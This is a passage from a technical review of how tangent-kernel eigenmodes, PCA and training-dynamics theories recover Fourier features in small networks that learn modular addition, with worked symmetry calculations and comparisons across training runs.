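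Gromov's formula also explains why the sum and difference families share a block. In an ideal hidden layer, these two families each account for 40% of the variation, and the a and b families account for 10% each. Because the sum and difference waves are equally large, we would expect one step after 56 eigenvectors instead of two steps of 28.

The 40% figure is consistent with the score of 26.53 out of 28, because the overlap score weights all directions in a block equally, regardless of eigenvalue, while the share that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measure weights each neuron by its amplitude. They point out that this share can change even if the span of the features does not. A block can contain the whole sum family while most of the hidden layer's activity lies elsewhere.

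### Rotating a block into single waves

Individual eigenvectors in the two blocks do not match individual Fourier modes. Lin attributes this to the symmetry of the data, since shifting a or b leaves the set of input pairs unchanged. Earlier versions of the study therefore rotated each block to align its directions with single modes.

The rotation sorts directions by how smoothly they vary over the input pairs. For a list v with one entry per pair, the roughness along a is

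R_a(v) = Σ (v(a, b) − v(a+1, b))²,

with a+1 taken modulo p. The procedure first finds the directions in the block with the lowest roughness along a, in the same way that PCA finds directions of extreme variance. In the first block, the smoothest 28 should be the waves in b, which do not vary along a at all. It then sorts those 28 directions by their roughness along b.

A unit-length wave in a with frequency k has roughness 2 − 2cos(2πk/p). At p=29, this is 0.05 for frequency 1, 0.18 for frequency 2 and 3.99 for frequency 14. Each frequency has a different roughness, so sorting by roughness separates them. The cosine and sine of one frequency have the same roughness, so sorting does not determine the phase. After the rotation, the directions in the first block matched the a and b modes one to one, in order of frequency.

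For the second block, Lin measured roughness along the two diagonals. A step from (a, b) to (a+1, b+1) leaves a−b unchanged, so the difference modes have zero roughness in that direction. It raises a+b by 2, which gives the sum modes a roughness of 2 − 2cos(4πk/p). This is lowest at frequencies 14 (0.05) and 1 (0.18). The block does not match the sum and difference modes perfectly, so the sum modes at these two frequencies mixed with difference modes. The match improved when Lin kept four more directions in the second sorting step.

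The one-to-one match adds no evidence of waves beyond the block's overlap score. On numbers arranged in a cycle, the Fourier modes are the solutions of the roughness measure. If a block spans the complete family of waves in *a*, sorting by roughness must therefore return those waves, regardless of what the network does. The same procedure would return the same waves from the centred one-hot inputs, with no network involved. The rotation is still a convenient way to display a block.

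Lin also tested whether someone could recognise the waves without already knowing the answer. An eigenvector u assigns numbers only to the inputs in the dataset, but one can extend it to any input x with the score

s(x) = Σ uᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

Lin started from 58 random input values and adjusted them by gradient ascent to raise this score. For a mode in b with frequency k, the 29 values for b settled into a pattern with k peaks, so a researcher could read the frequency from the pattern. But these modes came from the first block after rotation, so the roughness measure had already separated the frequencies. That block also exists in untrained networks.

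### Key frequencies in the transformer

The transformer is a stricter test because its key frequencies differ between runs. Lin's version has a 64-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 256 neurons. Its key frequencies in the main run are 1 and 12.

The gradients of different layers differ by orders of magnitude in this network, so the full kernel mostly reflects a single layer. Lin therefore computed a separate kernel for each of four groups of weights. The table compares the leading eigenmodes of these kernels with three sets of functions at the key frequencies. The maximum score for each set is 4. The disc functions are cos(θa) + cos(θb) and sin(θa) + sin(θb), the coordinates of the Pizza disc.

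| Weights | Eigenmodes | Disc functions | Sum modes | Difference modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output) | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Into the neurons | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Out of the neurons | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Out of the neurons | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Unembedding (final output weights) | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 | 0.02 |
| Unembedding (final output weights) | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

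Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. The chance formula gives 0.02 for five random directions and four modes among 841 dimensions, so Lin probably computed these controls differently from those for the hidden-layer network. Five random directions within the sum family, the stricter standard for key frequencies, would score 5 × 4 / 28 = 0.71 on the key modes. Five random functions of the form g(a) + g(b) would also score 0.71 against the disc functions. The observed scores of 3.86 to 3.97 are far above 0.71.

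This is the strongest evidence in the study that kernel eigenmodes identify the network's own features. Neither the input code nor the labels favour frequencies 1 and 12 over the other twelve, so the eigenmodes must reflect structure that the weights acquired in training.

The match before the neurons also fits a disc better than a torus or a Clock circle. At the two key frequencies, the cosines and sines of a and b together span eight dimensions, and the disc functions cover four of them. In a torus, all eight would have similar strength, and five eigenmodes drawn at random from them would score about 2.5 on the disc functions. The weights into the neurons score 3.89, which is much closer to what a disc would give. In a Clock circle, the sum modes would come first before the neurons, but they score only 0.05.

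In the kernel for the weights out of the neurons, the disc functions come first and the sum modes second, but this order is reversed in the kernel for the unembedding. This agrees with the circuit account, in which the neurons still carry large waves in a alone and in b alone, while the output depends mostly on waves in a+b.

It also means an eigenmode's rank does not measure its importance for the answer. In the original transformer, Nanda and colleagues kept only the sum modes of the key frequencies in the neurons, and the loss fell. If Lin's transformer behaves the same way, the five leading eigenmodes at the neurons' output describe activity that could be removed without raising the loss.

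In this run, Lin could choose the number of eigenmodes from the spectrum because the eigenvalues drop sharply after the fifth in all four kernels. They drop again after the ninth in the last two kernels. Two frequencies account for only four waves, and Lin suggests the fifth direction is a constant or something similar, mixed with the waves. It remains unexplained why this direction's eigenvalue is not much larger than the others, as it is in the hidden-layer network.

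### Four further transformer runs

Lin repeated the experiment with four more random seeds and stopped each run after 4,000 epochs. These runs generally lacked sharp drops in the spectrum, so the number of eigenmodes had to come from the known number of key frequencies. In each kernel, the first set has one more eigenmode than there are key waves, and the next set has as many eigenmodes as key waves. The table gives each overlap as a percentage of its maximum. The last column gives the overlap for random directions within the relevant family, for the first and next sets.

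| Test accuracy | Key frequencies | Attention, disc | Into neurons, disc | Out of neurons, first set, disc | Out of neurons, next set, sum | Unembedding, first set, sum | Unembedding, next set, disc | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 93 | 96 | 73 | 68 | 99 | 99 | 18, 14 |
| 96.9% | 4 | 83 | 92 | 91 | 54 | 80 | 86 | 32, 29 |
| 91.9% | 3 | 78 | 77 | 62 | 38 | 71 | 60 | 25, 21 |
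| 67.0% | 4 | 63 | 68 | 67 | 43 | 55 | 54 | 32, 29 |

Every overlap is above its chance level, but by widely varying margins. With four key frequencies, the key modes make up 8 of the 28 dimensions in a family, so random directions within the family have an overlap of about 30%. The 43% in the last row is therefore much weaker evidence of a match than the 99% in the first.

In four of the six columns of overlaps, runs with higher test accuracy also have higher overlaps. Lin suspects that the weaker runs had not finished training and that their eigenmodes were still aligning. This is plausible, but the most accurate run also has the fewest key frequencies, which might explain its higher overlaps instead, and four runs are too few to separate the two explanations. Training the same four networks until they all reach 100% test accuracy would help to show which is right.

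Some of the lower scores come from where the eigenmodes are divided into sets. In the run with 100% accuracy, the first set at the neurons' output scores 2.92 out of 4 on the disc functions and 1.00 on the sum modes. The next set scores 0.98 and 2.70. Eigenvectors are orthogonal, so the two sets' scores can be added, giving 3.90 for the disc functions and 3.70 for the sum modes. The nine eigenmodes together therefore contain almost all the expected waves, and about one sum mode ranks higher than it did in the main run.

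In the run with 67% accuracy, by contrast, the two sets at the neurons' output together cover 78% of the disc functions but only 53% of the sum modes. The leading eigenmodes therefore only partly capture the waves needed for the answer.

The difference modes also vary between runs. At the neurons' output, the next set scores 2.43 out of 8 on them in the run with 96.9% accuracy and 1.59 out of 6 in the run with 91.9%. In the main run, the nine leading eigenmodes score only 0.04 out of 4. This is surprising because the neurons in that run seem to receive a disc. In a disc, all neurons of one frequency produce the wave cos(θ(a−b)) with the same phase, while the phases of their sum waves vary between neurons. The difference wave should therefore have about twice the eigenvalue of each sum wave and rank ahead of them. Its near absence suggests that the attention layer in the main run does more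 than add two vectors, although the leading eigenmodes before the neurons look like a disc. Separating the neurons by frequency and checking how their inputs vary with a−b would test this.

### From correlation to intervention

All of these scores are correlations between two sets of functions. Lin did not test whether changing the network along an eigenmode changes its answers, so the causal evidence for these waves still comes from circuit analysis.

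Such a test would be easy to run on networks this small. Each neuron and each eigenmode has one value for each of the 841 pairs. One could subtract each neuron's component along the chosen eigenmodes, pass the altered activations to the output weights, and measure the loss. Nanda and colleagues did nearly the same with Fourier waves. In Lin's main run, the result for the sum modes is almost certain in advance, because an overlap of 3.94 out of 4 means that removing the eigenmodes would remove nearly the same waves. The runs with weaker overlaps would be more informative. If removing the eigenmodes there harmed accuracy more than removing an equal number of Fourier modes, the eigenmodes would capture something in those networks that the Fourier description misses.

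PCA on the same layer's activations would also be a stronger and fairer baseline than random vectors, which are easy to beat, and it takes much less compute than finding the kernel's eigenmodes. The comparison is especially relevant for the last layer, where the two methods are almost identical for algebraic reasons explained in the next section. Lin used PCA as the baseline in a later experiment on a language model.

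Lin also names several open problems. It is unclear when the transformer's spectrum develops sharp drops, and without them a researcher who does not know the key frequencies cannot tell how many eigenmodes to keep. It is also unclear which properties of the weights and data produce such clean results, even though the kernels of these small networks have closed formulas. In larger models, researchers would have to approximate the leading eigenvectors without building the whole kernel.

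As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's study from that month examines closely related networks but measures hidden activations, not tangent kernels. The only evidence for the key-frequency result is therefore five training runs by one researcher, all at p=29.

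## How much of the agreement follows from symmetry and algebra alone?

Some matches between kernel eigenmodes and Fourier modes would appear even in a network that has learned nothing, because the inputs are symmetric. Others appear because two methods compute the same matrix under different names. Only the remaining matches are evidence about what a network learned.

### Why shift symmetry produces Fourier modes

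Suppose a matrix M has rows and columns labeled 0 to p−1, and adding 1 to both labels modulo p never changes an entry, so M(x+1, y+1) = M(x, y). Repeating the shift shows that each entry depends only on the difference d = y−x modulo p, so we can write it as m(d). If M is a kernel matrix, then M(x, y) = M(y, x) as well, so m(d) = m(−d).

Now multiply M by the wave cos(θy), where θ is 2πk/p. Entry x of the result is

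Σ m(d)·cos(θ(x+d)) = cos(θx)·Σ m(d)cos(θd) − sin(θx)·Σ m(d)sin(θd),

where every sum runs over d from 0 to p−1. The last sum is zero because the terms for d and −d cancel. The sum before it does not depend on x, so multiplying by M only rescales the wave. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is Σ m(d)cos(θd). The same steps work for the sine, with the same eigenvalue, and for the constant function. Together these functions form a basis, so M has no further eigenvalues. (If m(d) and m(−d) differ, M also rotates the wave within its cosine and sine plane, and the eigenvectors are the complex waves cos(θx) ± i·sin(θx).)

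Here is an example with p=5, where m(0)=3, m(1)=m(4)=1 and m(2)=m(3)=0.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The cosine of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Multiplying the top row by these values gives 3 + 0.309 + 0.309 = 3.618, and the next row gives 1 + 0.927 − 0.809 = 1.118, which is 3.618 times 0.309. Each remaining row also gives 3.618 times the corresponding cosine value. The eigenvalues are 5 for the constant, 3.618 for the cosine and sine of frequency 1, and 1.382 for the cosine and sine of frequency 2.

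The waves would still be eigenvectors if the entries 3, 1 and 0 were replaced with other numbers, though the eigenvalues would change. If every entry off the diagonal were 1, for example, the constant would have eigenvalue 7 and all four waves would have eigenvalue 2. Every nonzero list that sums to zero would then be an eigenvector, including (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), so the waves would be just one of many possible choices of eigenvectors.

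The argument extends to kernels over pairs (a, b). If shifting a alone or b alone leaves the kernel unchanged, its eigenvectors are the waves in ka+lb, for all whole numbers k and l. These include the four mode families and the waves that mix a and b at unequal frequencies. Symmetry therefore provides the candidate eigenvectors, but only the eigenvalues can show which ones matter to a network. The argument also requires a dataset that contains every shifted pair. It holds approximately for a random subset and fails for ordinary addition, where sums never wrap around.

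### The kernel of an untrained network

Lin derived formulas for the kernel of the hidden-layer network and used shift symmetry to explain in outline why the first block of 56 eigenvectors exists before training. Averaging the formula for the first layer over random weights gives the block's size and the rest of the spectrum.

Write u and v for a neuron's weights for the two input numbers and w for its weight to one answer. For that answer, the kernel of the first-layer weights is

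K₁ = 4·(d_a + d_b)·Σ w²(u_a + v_b)(u_a′ + v_b′),

where the sum runs over the neurons. Here d_a is 1 if the two input pairs have the same a and 0 otherwise, and d_b does the same for b. The factor d_a + d_b comes from the one-hot code, because two input pairs use a common first-layer weight only if they have a number in common.

Suppose the weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance in the input layer. The product u_a·u_a′ then averages to that variance if a = a′ and to zero otherwise, and the same holds for b. The products of a u with a v average to zero. In a wide network, the sum over neurons is therefore proportional to d_a + d_b, and the kernel is proportional to

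(d_a + d_b)².

Its entries are 4 for a pair compared with itself, 1 for two pairs with one number in common, and 0 for all others. At p=29, each pair has 28 others with the same a, 28 with the same b, and 784 with neither. This is enough to find every eigenvalue:

- **The constant function.** Each row adds up to 4 + 28 + 28 = 60.
- **A function f(a) with mean zero.** The pair itself contributes 4f(a), and the 28 pairs with the same a contribute 28f(a). The 28 pairs with the same b contain every other value of a once, so they contribute −f(a). The total is 31f(a). Functions of b work the same way.
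- **A function that sums to zero for every fixed a and every fixed b.** The pair itself contributes 4 times its value, and each set of 28 contributes −1 times its value, which leaves an eigenvalue of 2.

For any p, the eigenvalues are proportional to 2p+2 (once), p+2 (2(p−1) times) and 2 ((p−1)² times). At p=29, they are 60 (once), 31 (56 times) and 2 (784 times). As a check, these add up to 3,364, which equals the sum of the 841 diagonal entries, each equal to 4.

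This reproduces the first block without any training. In a network with 512 neurons, random fluctuations would spread the eigenvalues around these values, but the gap between 31 and 2 is wide enough that the block should remain separate. The fluctuations would also split the block's 56 equal eigenvalues arbitrarily, so each eigenvector would be a mixture of waves rather than a single wave.

The kernel of the output weights has the same structure. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, calculated its average for random weights in the same architecture. For a single answer it is proportional to

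4 + (κ−1)(d_a + d_b) + 4·d_a·d_b,

where κ is the kurtosis of the input weights, a measure of how heavy the tails of their distribution are. It is 3 for a normal distribution. At p=29, normal weights give eigenvalues of 3,484 for the constant, 62 for the 56 functions of a or b alone, and 4 for the remaining 784. The constant has a very large eigenvalue because squared activations are never negative. This is probably why a single eigenvector sits far above both blocks in Lin's spectrum.

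### Why the first block does not predict waves

The centred one-hot inputs span the same 56 dimensions as the a and b families, so the first block matches the inputs as closely as it matches the waves.

The untrained kernel does not contain enough information to predict that the network will use Fourier features, although Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted this from it. The kernel is symmetric under every relabelling of the inputs, not just under shifts. Suppose we exchange the numbers 3 and 17 wherever they occur as a. Two pairs have the same a after the exchange exactly when they had the same a before it, so the average kernel is unchanged. But a wave in the relabelled numbers is a different function from a wave in the original numbers. Both functions lie in the block, and the kernel cannot be used to choose between them.

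Mohamadi and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. If a network starts from independent random weights and trains by gradient descent, relabelling a, b and the answers, even with a different relabelling for each, only relabels what the network learns. The network can therefore learn the order of the numbers only from the training answers, which link each pair to its sum.

Before training, the sum modes also have the same eigenvalue as most other modes. They belong to the group of 784 with eigenvalue 2, together with the difference modes and the waves that mix a and b at unequal frequencies. Kernel regression with this matrix therefore does not favour functions of a+b. Mohamadi and colleagues show that any kernel method with this symmetry must be trained on at least a fixed fraction of all pairs to generalise. With fewer pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that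 of a model that always outputs zero. They note that a large squared error does not necessarily mean many wrong answers, so the result does not directly bound accuracy.

### Where kernel eigenmodes are principal components

In the last layers of the transformer, kernel eigenmodes and principal components agree for a purely algebraic reason. The unembedding turns the final activation vector r(x) into a score for each answer i:

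f_i(x) = Σ_j U_ij·r_j(x).

The derivative of this score with respect to the weight U_ij is r_j(x), and its derivative with respect to any other answer's weights is zero. As Lin points out, the kernel for one answer is therefore

K(x, x′) = r(x)·r(x′),

which is the Gram matrix of the final activations, the table of their inner products. It no longer depends on the unembedding weights at all.

To see the connection with PCA, put the activations into a matrix R with one row for each input pair. PCA without centring finds the eigenvectors of RᵀR, which are directions in activation space. The kernel eigenmodes are eigenvectors of RRᵀ, which are lists with one number per input pair. If v is a principal direction, then RᵀRv = λv, and multiplying both sides by R gives

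RRᵀ(Rv) = λ(Rv).

The list Rv, which contains the projections of all the activations onto v, is a kernel eigenmode with the same eigenvalue as v. For example, if three inputs have activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 0), the leading principal direction is (1, 0), with eigenvalue 8, and the projections onto it are 2, 0 and −2. The Gram matrix has the rows (4, 0, −4), (0, 1, 0) and (−4, 0, 4). Multiplying it by (2, 0, −2) gives (16, 0, −16), which is 8 times the original list.

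The kernel for the weights out of the neurons is the Gram matrix of the neurons' activations, multiplied by the squared length of the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. This factor rescales all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. In the hidden-layer network, the kernel for the output weights is the Gram matrix of the hidden activations, with no extra factor.

At these layers, uncentred PCA and the tangent kernel returning the same modes would not count as agreement between two methods. Lin's scores of 3.90 to 3.97 for the weights out of the neurons and the unembedding are effectively results about PCA. They still show that the leading components match the key Fourier modes, which algebra does not guarantee. The kernel also shares PCA's difficulty with frequencies of equal variance.

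Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean activation first, so its results can differ slightly. Centring removes the constant function, which is probably the extra fifth direction in Lin's leading sets. Unless both methods use the same centring, a difference in preprocessing could look like a difference between the methods.

Earlier in the network, the identity holds only in part. For the weights into the neurons, the kernel is the entry-by-entry product of two matrices. The first is the Gram matrix of the activations entering the neurons. With ReLU, each entry of the second is a sum over the neurons active on both inputs, weighted by the square of each neuron's effect on the answer. Multiplying entry by entry can create new frequencies. If one matrix contains a wave of frequency 12 in a−a′ and the other a wave of frequency 1, the product contains frequencies 11 and 13.

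Even so, the eigenmodes of the product can stay close to the principal components. If each neuron is active on half the input pairs, the constant function accounts for half the trace (the sum of eigenvalues) of the matrix of shared active neurons. Multiplying by that constant part reproduces the Gram matrix, while the other half of the trace may be spread over many waves. This could explain why Lin's five leading eigenmodes for these weights scored 3.89 out of 4 on functions at the key frequencies.

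Lin also shows that the pattern extends to deeper transformers. The kernel for any weight matrix combines the Gram matrix of the activations entering it with a second matrix that describes how later parts of the network respond. Kernel eigenmodes and activation directions therefore have some resemblance by construction at every layer. They are exactly equal only where the second matrix has the same value for every pair of inputs.

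### What training adds to the kernel

Gromov's formula makes it possible to calculate the kernel of an ideal trained network as well. Assume that all 14 frequencies at p=29 have equally many neurons, the phases are evenly spread, and the input and output waves have the same size. Averaging Lin's first-layer formula over phases and answers then gives

K₁ = ½·[p(d_a + d_b)² − 2(d_a + d_b)].

The term in p is the untrained network's kernel. It reappears because summing cos(2πk(a−a′)/p) over all frequencies k gives a function that is large when a = a′ and has the same small value everywhere else.

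The same averaging applied to the output weights gives the remaining entries in this table. The units are arbitrary but the same throughout.

| Functions | Number | First-layer kernel | Output-layer kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 812 | 11,774 | 12,586 |
| a and b families | 56 | 420.5 | 52.6 | 473.1 |
| Sum and difference families | 56 | 29 | 210.3 | 239.3 |
| Waves at unequal frequencies | 728 | 29 | 0 | 29 |

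The eigenvalues of the first-layer kernel are in the ratio 56 : 29 : 2, compared with 60 : 31 : 2 before training. Even perfect learning barely changes this kernel, so the first block of a trained network gives almost no information about what the network learned.

The total has one isolated eigenvalue followed by two blocks of 56, in the order that Lin observed. The sum and difference families have larger eigenvalues than the other waves only because of the output-layer kernel. This requires each neuron to have the same frequency for a and b, which is not true of random weights, so the second block is a result of training. The order of the blocks depends on the assumption that the input and output waves are equal in size. If the input waves were more than about 1.6 times as large as the output waves, the sum and difference families would come first.

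Symmetry also leaves the transformer's key frequencies undetermined. If a, b and the answer c are all multiplied by any number m from 1 to p−1, modulo p, the equation a+b=c still holds. A wave of frequency k in the new numbers has frequency mk in the old ones, so at p=29, multiplying by 12 turns frequency 1 into frequency 12. When p is prime, some m turns any nonzero frequency into any other, so all nonzero frequencies are equivalent for the task.

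Symmetry also doesn't determine how many frequencies a network uses. Giving all 14 equal strength would respect every symmetry of the task, but Lin's main transformer uses only two.

### Why training favours one frequency per neuron

A network can add correctly without single-frequency neurons. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, constructed weights for the squared network that fit every input pair and are not sparse in frequency. Most of the proposed explanations for why training tends to avoid such weights rest on the same piece of algebra.

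Suppose a neuron's weights have mean zero. Its contribution to the right answer's score is (u_a + v_b)²·w_{a+b}, and averaged over all pairs, only the product 2·u_a·v_b·w_{a+b} survives. Written in waves, this average is proportional to

Σ U_k·V_k·W_k·cos(α_k + β_k − γ_k),

where U_k, V_k and W_k are the sizes of the neuron's three waves at frequency k, and the Greek letters are their phases. The cosine is largest when the output phase equals the sum of the input phases, which is Gromov's phase rule.

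The sum over frequencies of the product of the three sizes is larger when a neuron concentrates its weights on fewer frequencies. If each of the three weight lists has a total squared size of 1, a neuron that puts everything into one frequency with matching phases has a sum of 1. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each wave has size 0.71, each product is 0.35, and the sum is 0.71. With three equal frequencies, the sum is 0.58.

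#### Margin maximisation

Morwani and colleagues look for the network with the largest margin, meaning the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the input pair where that lead is smallest. This margin is hard to analyse because the best wrong answer depends on all the neurons together. They instead compare the right answer with the average of the wrong answers and weight all input pairs equally. The margin then becomes a sum over neurons, so each neuron can be optimised alone. This leads to single frequencies and matching phases.

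The simplification is valid only if the trained network gives every wrong answer the same score, which requires all the frequencies. Using all of them also produces a larger margin. At p=29, with strengths that add up to 1, frequencies 1 and 12 give a margin of 0.31, while all 14 frequencies give 1.04.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, with neurons that raise their total input to the power k. The network needs at least 2^(2k−2)·(p−1) neurons, which is 4(p−1) for two numbers. In each neuron of such a network, all the waves have the same size, as the calculation of the trained kernel assumed. They tested sums of four numbers at p=47 with the required 2,944 neurons. After training, nearly all of each neuron's Fourier power was at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over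 the frequencies.

These theorems connect to training through an earlier result: as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero, the margin of the network that minimizes the loss approaches the largest possible. Gradient descent need not find that minimum. The theory also uses a non-standard penalty, to which He and colleagues object, that adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight sizes. A neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, so its contribution can be divided among several smaller neurons without increasing this penalty. Under ordinary weight decay, which adds up squares, splitting it equally between two neurons raises the penalty by 26%. The guarantee that every frequency appears might therefore not hold under ordinary weight decay.

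Morwani and colleagues found single-frequency neurons in a ReLU network trained at p=71 with the ordinary squared penalty, so that part of the result seems robust. However, Mohamadi and colleagues say in a footnote that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution.

#### Alternating gradient flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training from very small starting weights. At first every neuron is dormant, because its weights are too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron's weights change direction much faster than they grow. They turn to maximise the neuron's utility, which measures how well its output correlates with the network's remaining error. Once a neuron grows large enough to become active, the active neurons together reduce the loss. The remaining error then defines a new utility for the neurons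 that are still dormant.

For modular addition, the utility is the sum of triple products above, with each frequency's term multiplied by the cube of its strength in the input code. At p=20, Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest frequency first and the weakest last, as the theory predicts.

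A one-hot code contains all frequencies at equal strength, so this theory predicts no order for the networks in the other studies. Kunin and colleagues also state that neurons at the strongest frequency are the only local maxima of the utility, which looks too strong. Moving a small amount ε of a neuron's weights from a weaker frequency to the strongest one lowers the utility in proportion to ε² and raises it only in proportion to ε³. Neurons at weaker frequencies should therefore be stable too, so the starting weights could affect the outcome more.

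#### The lottery within each neuron

He et al. attribute each neuron's dominant frequency to its random starting weights, which contain every frequency in small amounts. They prove that the frequency with the largest initial size and the best-matched phases outgrows the others, and they call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

The triple product explains why a small initial advantage is enough for one frequency to outgrow another. Each wave grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three waves of a frequency have size x and matching phases, x grows at a rate proportional to x². Take two frequencies that start at 0.10 and 0.08, in units where the growth rate equals x². By time 9, they have reached 1.0 and 0.29, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 3.5.

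Each neuron settles on a frequency separately, which also explains why their hidden-layer network uses all 11 frequencies at p=23. If each of the 512 neurons ends up with a random frequency, the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible.

#### Data statistics

The analysis by He and colleagues and the margin theorems both start with the weights written as waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derive the waves from statistics of the training data. For each value of a, they tabulate how often each combination of b and answer c occurs. In the full dataset, c always equals a+b, so the table for a is 1/p times the matrix that shifts every number by a. Shifts give the same result in any order, so the shift matrices share a set of eigenvectors, which are the Fourier modes.

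For small weights, these tables determine the leading terms of the gradient. In Fourier form, the equations separate by frequency, and each frequency grows through the product of its own waves, as in the lottery. Weight decay adds a threshold, so in the two-frequency example, a decay rate of 0.09 would let the wave at 0.10 grow while the wave at 0.08 shrank to zero.

This account also explains how a network comes to use waves even though its untrained kernel favours no particular order of the numbers. The shifts come from the answers, so another operation should produce other features. Wang and colleagues tested this with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, on the numbers 0 to 63. The XOR tables share a different set of eigenvectors, the Hadamard basis, whose members take only two values, one positive and one negative. During training, the neurons that grew became concentrated on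 single members of that basis. This is good evidence that the operation determines the features, because the one-hot code is the same for both operations.

Wang and colleagues' test of frequency selection is smaller. They simulated 50 neurons at p=7, once with the exact gradient and once with only its leading terms. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. p=7 allows only three frequencies, so random guesses would be right about a third of the time. They do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

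#### The gap for transformers

These theories explain single-frequency neurons in networks with one hidden layer, but not the transformer's small set of key frequencies. Lin's transformer has 256 neurons and 14 possible frequencies. If each neuron settled on a frequency independently, the chance of missing even one frequency would be less than one in ten million, yet the main run used only two. The selection must therefore involve something the neurons share. The embedding table is a plausible candidate, because every neuron receives information about a and b through it, but none of the theorems covers such a network.

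## Do the methods see the Fourier modes appear at the same time in training?

A method can find the Fourier modes of a trained network just because the inputs and labels already contain them. Tracking when the modes appear in the method's results during training helps to rule this out. If they appear before the network uses them, they must come from the inputs, the labels or the architecture. The method is more likely to be detecting the network's own mechanism if they appear while that mechanism is forming.

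This comparison needs a separate measure of when the network starts to use the Fourier modes. Test accuracy is a poor measure, because a network can contain a working Fourier mechanism for a long time while memorised answers still cause errors on new pairs.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned their removal tests into two measures they could compute throughout training. For both, they first wrote the network's output scores as sums of waves in a and b.

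The restricted loss uses only the constant term and the 20 products of sines and cosines that make up the sum waves at the five key frequencies. It is low if the Fourier mechanism can produce the correct answers on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can get those pairs right from memory.

The excluded loss works because memorised answers are spread thinly over all the waves. If a lookup table stored the answers to a random 30% of the pairs, deleting five frequencies would lower the score for each stored answer by only about 3%, whereas a network that relied entirely on those five would lose its whole score.

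In the main transformer, the two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

From about epoch 1,400, the network was replacing memorised answers on its training pairs with answers computed from Fourier modes, although the training loss stayed flat. The test loss did not drop until about 8,000 epochs later. Nanda and colleagues attribute the replacement to weight decay, because the sum of the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation. The sum fell more sharply during cleanup, when the network lost its now redundant memorised answers.

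They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the embedding table and the output weights are spread across frequencies. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate, and it rose sharply only during cleanup. A method that finds frequencies in the weights could therefore date the modes' appearance thousands of epochs later than one that finds them in the same network's outputs. Both dates would be correct, because until cleanup the weights contain the old memorised answers as well as the new mechanism.

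This makes timing a difficult test for weight decompositions, and no published study appears to have tracked singular vectors or parameter components while a network learned modular addition. Nobody could have computed either of the two losses during training, because both rely on the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network.

### The kernel's two blocks during training

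Lin computed the tangent kernel at checkpoints during training. In the hidden-layer network, test accuracy rises from 0% to 100% between epochs 75 and 100. The first block of 56 eigenvectors already overlaps with the a and b Fourier families before training begins, because the symmetry of the inputs requires it, so the overlap is not evidence of anything the network learned.

The second block does better. Its overlap with the sum family starts small and rises smoothly until about when test accuracy stops climbing. It rises fastest around epoch 75, when test accuracy starts to climb. The small starting value matches the prediction from the average untrained kernel, where the sum modes are among 784 modes that share one eigenvalue. In that case, 56 random directions from the group would score 56 × 28 / 784 = 2 out of 28.

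In the transformer, the overlap between the unembedding kernel's five leading eigenmodes and the sum modes also grows fastest at about epoch 200, when test accuracy starts to climb.

The restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues behaves similarly. It begins to decline before the test loss does, and its curve has an inflection point when grokking begins. But this is only a resemblance between curves from different networks. Lin did not compute restricted or excluded loss, and Nanda and colleagues did not compute a kernel. The curves also can't be aligned by epoch, since one network needed about 100 epochs to generalise and the other more than 10,000. Computing all three quantities on checkpoints from one training run would show whether they change together.

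Lin's curve for the second block also depends on the modes' rank as well as their growth. The block contains eigenvectors 57 to 112, so a sum mode counts toward the score only once its eigenvalue has passed those of hundreds of other modes. The sum modes could grow for some time without raising the score much, then raise it quickly as they move up the ranking. Once they are all in the block, the score cannot increase further, even if their eigenvalues keep growing. Plotting the average eigenvalue of the sum modes alongside that of the other modes would show their growth directly.

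In the transformer, uncentred PCA on the final activations would show the modes appearing at the same epoch, because it finds the same modes as the unembedding kernel. Part of the rise was inevitable, because the unembedding acts directly on these activations and a network can answer every test pair correctly only if its scores depend on a+b. The growth before accuracy climbs is therefore more informative than the growth during the climb.

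### Hidden features under a flat loss

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan followed the hidden features themselves in October 2026. Their main measure is the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden layer that lies in the sum family:

A = (variance within the sum family) / (total variance),

with both variances added up over all neurons, so that neurons with large activations count for more.

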